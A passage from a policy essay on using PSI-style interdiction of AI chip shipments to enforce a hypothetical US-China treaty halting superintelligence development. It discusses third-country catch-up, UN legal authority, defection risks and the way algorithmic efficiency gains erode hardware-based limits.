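Suppose the United States and China have both agreed to stop, and the worry is a third country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two stopped, the next developer might catch up with them in a couple of years. That developer could be a rich state outside the treaty, or a company that moved to one because of the ban.

Shipments for prohibited AI projects are a much better fit for the PSI's methods. The third country would have almost nowhere to buy chips, because the American, Taiwanese and Chinese suppliers would all be inside the agreement. China could close the electronics markets and trading companies that many smuggled goods pass through, and it would have no reason to punish Malaysia for a seizure it had requested. Large purchases would stand out, and the third country probably couldn't build a competitive chip industry without years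 of foreign help.

The legal position would also improve. If Russia, Britain and France didn't object, the Security Council could ban the supply of AI chips to the country concerned and require every state to seize them. Port officials even in countries outside the treaty would then have legal grounds to seize a shipment, which the United States lacked when it had to release the So San. The accusation that the Americans were protecting their own companies would also be much less convincing, but countries outside the deal would accuse the two strongest AI powers of keeping the chips and stopping others from catching up. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access. Under the draft, they could join and use monitored chips, but only Washington and Beijing would have votes on the treaty's Council at first.

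The record against North Korea is a reason for caution. China and Russia both voted for the UN sanctions, yet goods still crossed the Chinese border and Russia later bought North Korean shells. The draft requires both leading powers to agree before the coalition can act, so either could block action if it decided that a friendly country's AI project was harmless or useful. Scher and colleagues expect shared fear to keep the two cooperating, since superintelligence built anywhere would threaten both. Leaders who believed that would have a much stronger reason to enforce the ban than China had to enforce sanctions on North Korean coal. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

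A member could also defect after years of buying chips legally, and Scher and Thiergart point out that shared export controls are hard to keep robust against this. The draft treaty would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its chips. A state leaving to build superintelligence might ignore both requirements, and interdiction couldn't stop it from using chips already inside its borders.

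### If projects need fewer chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, which is a problem for both kinds of coalition. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that loses half its chips can make up the loss through about seven and a half months of improvement in methods. After four years, roughly 1,200 chips could do the work of 100,000 today. They would fit in about 150 servers weighing 20 tonnes in total, a small load for one cargo plane.

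Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Another discovery like that could make a coalition's limits and list of goods out of date before its members could meet.

The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research reduces the hardware a project needs. Its technical body could also lower the computing limits immediately for 30 days, and permanently if neither the United States nor China objected. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than searching cargo, and customs officers could not enforce it, because a better algorithm can be emailed abroad. Lowering the limits is easier, but it makes ever smaller shipments worth smuggling. Interdiction would be most useful in the first few years of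 a ban, while a dangerous project still needed more hardware than a smuggler could easily hide.
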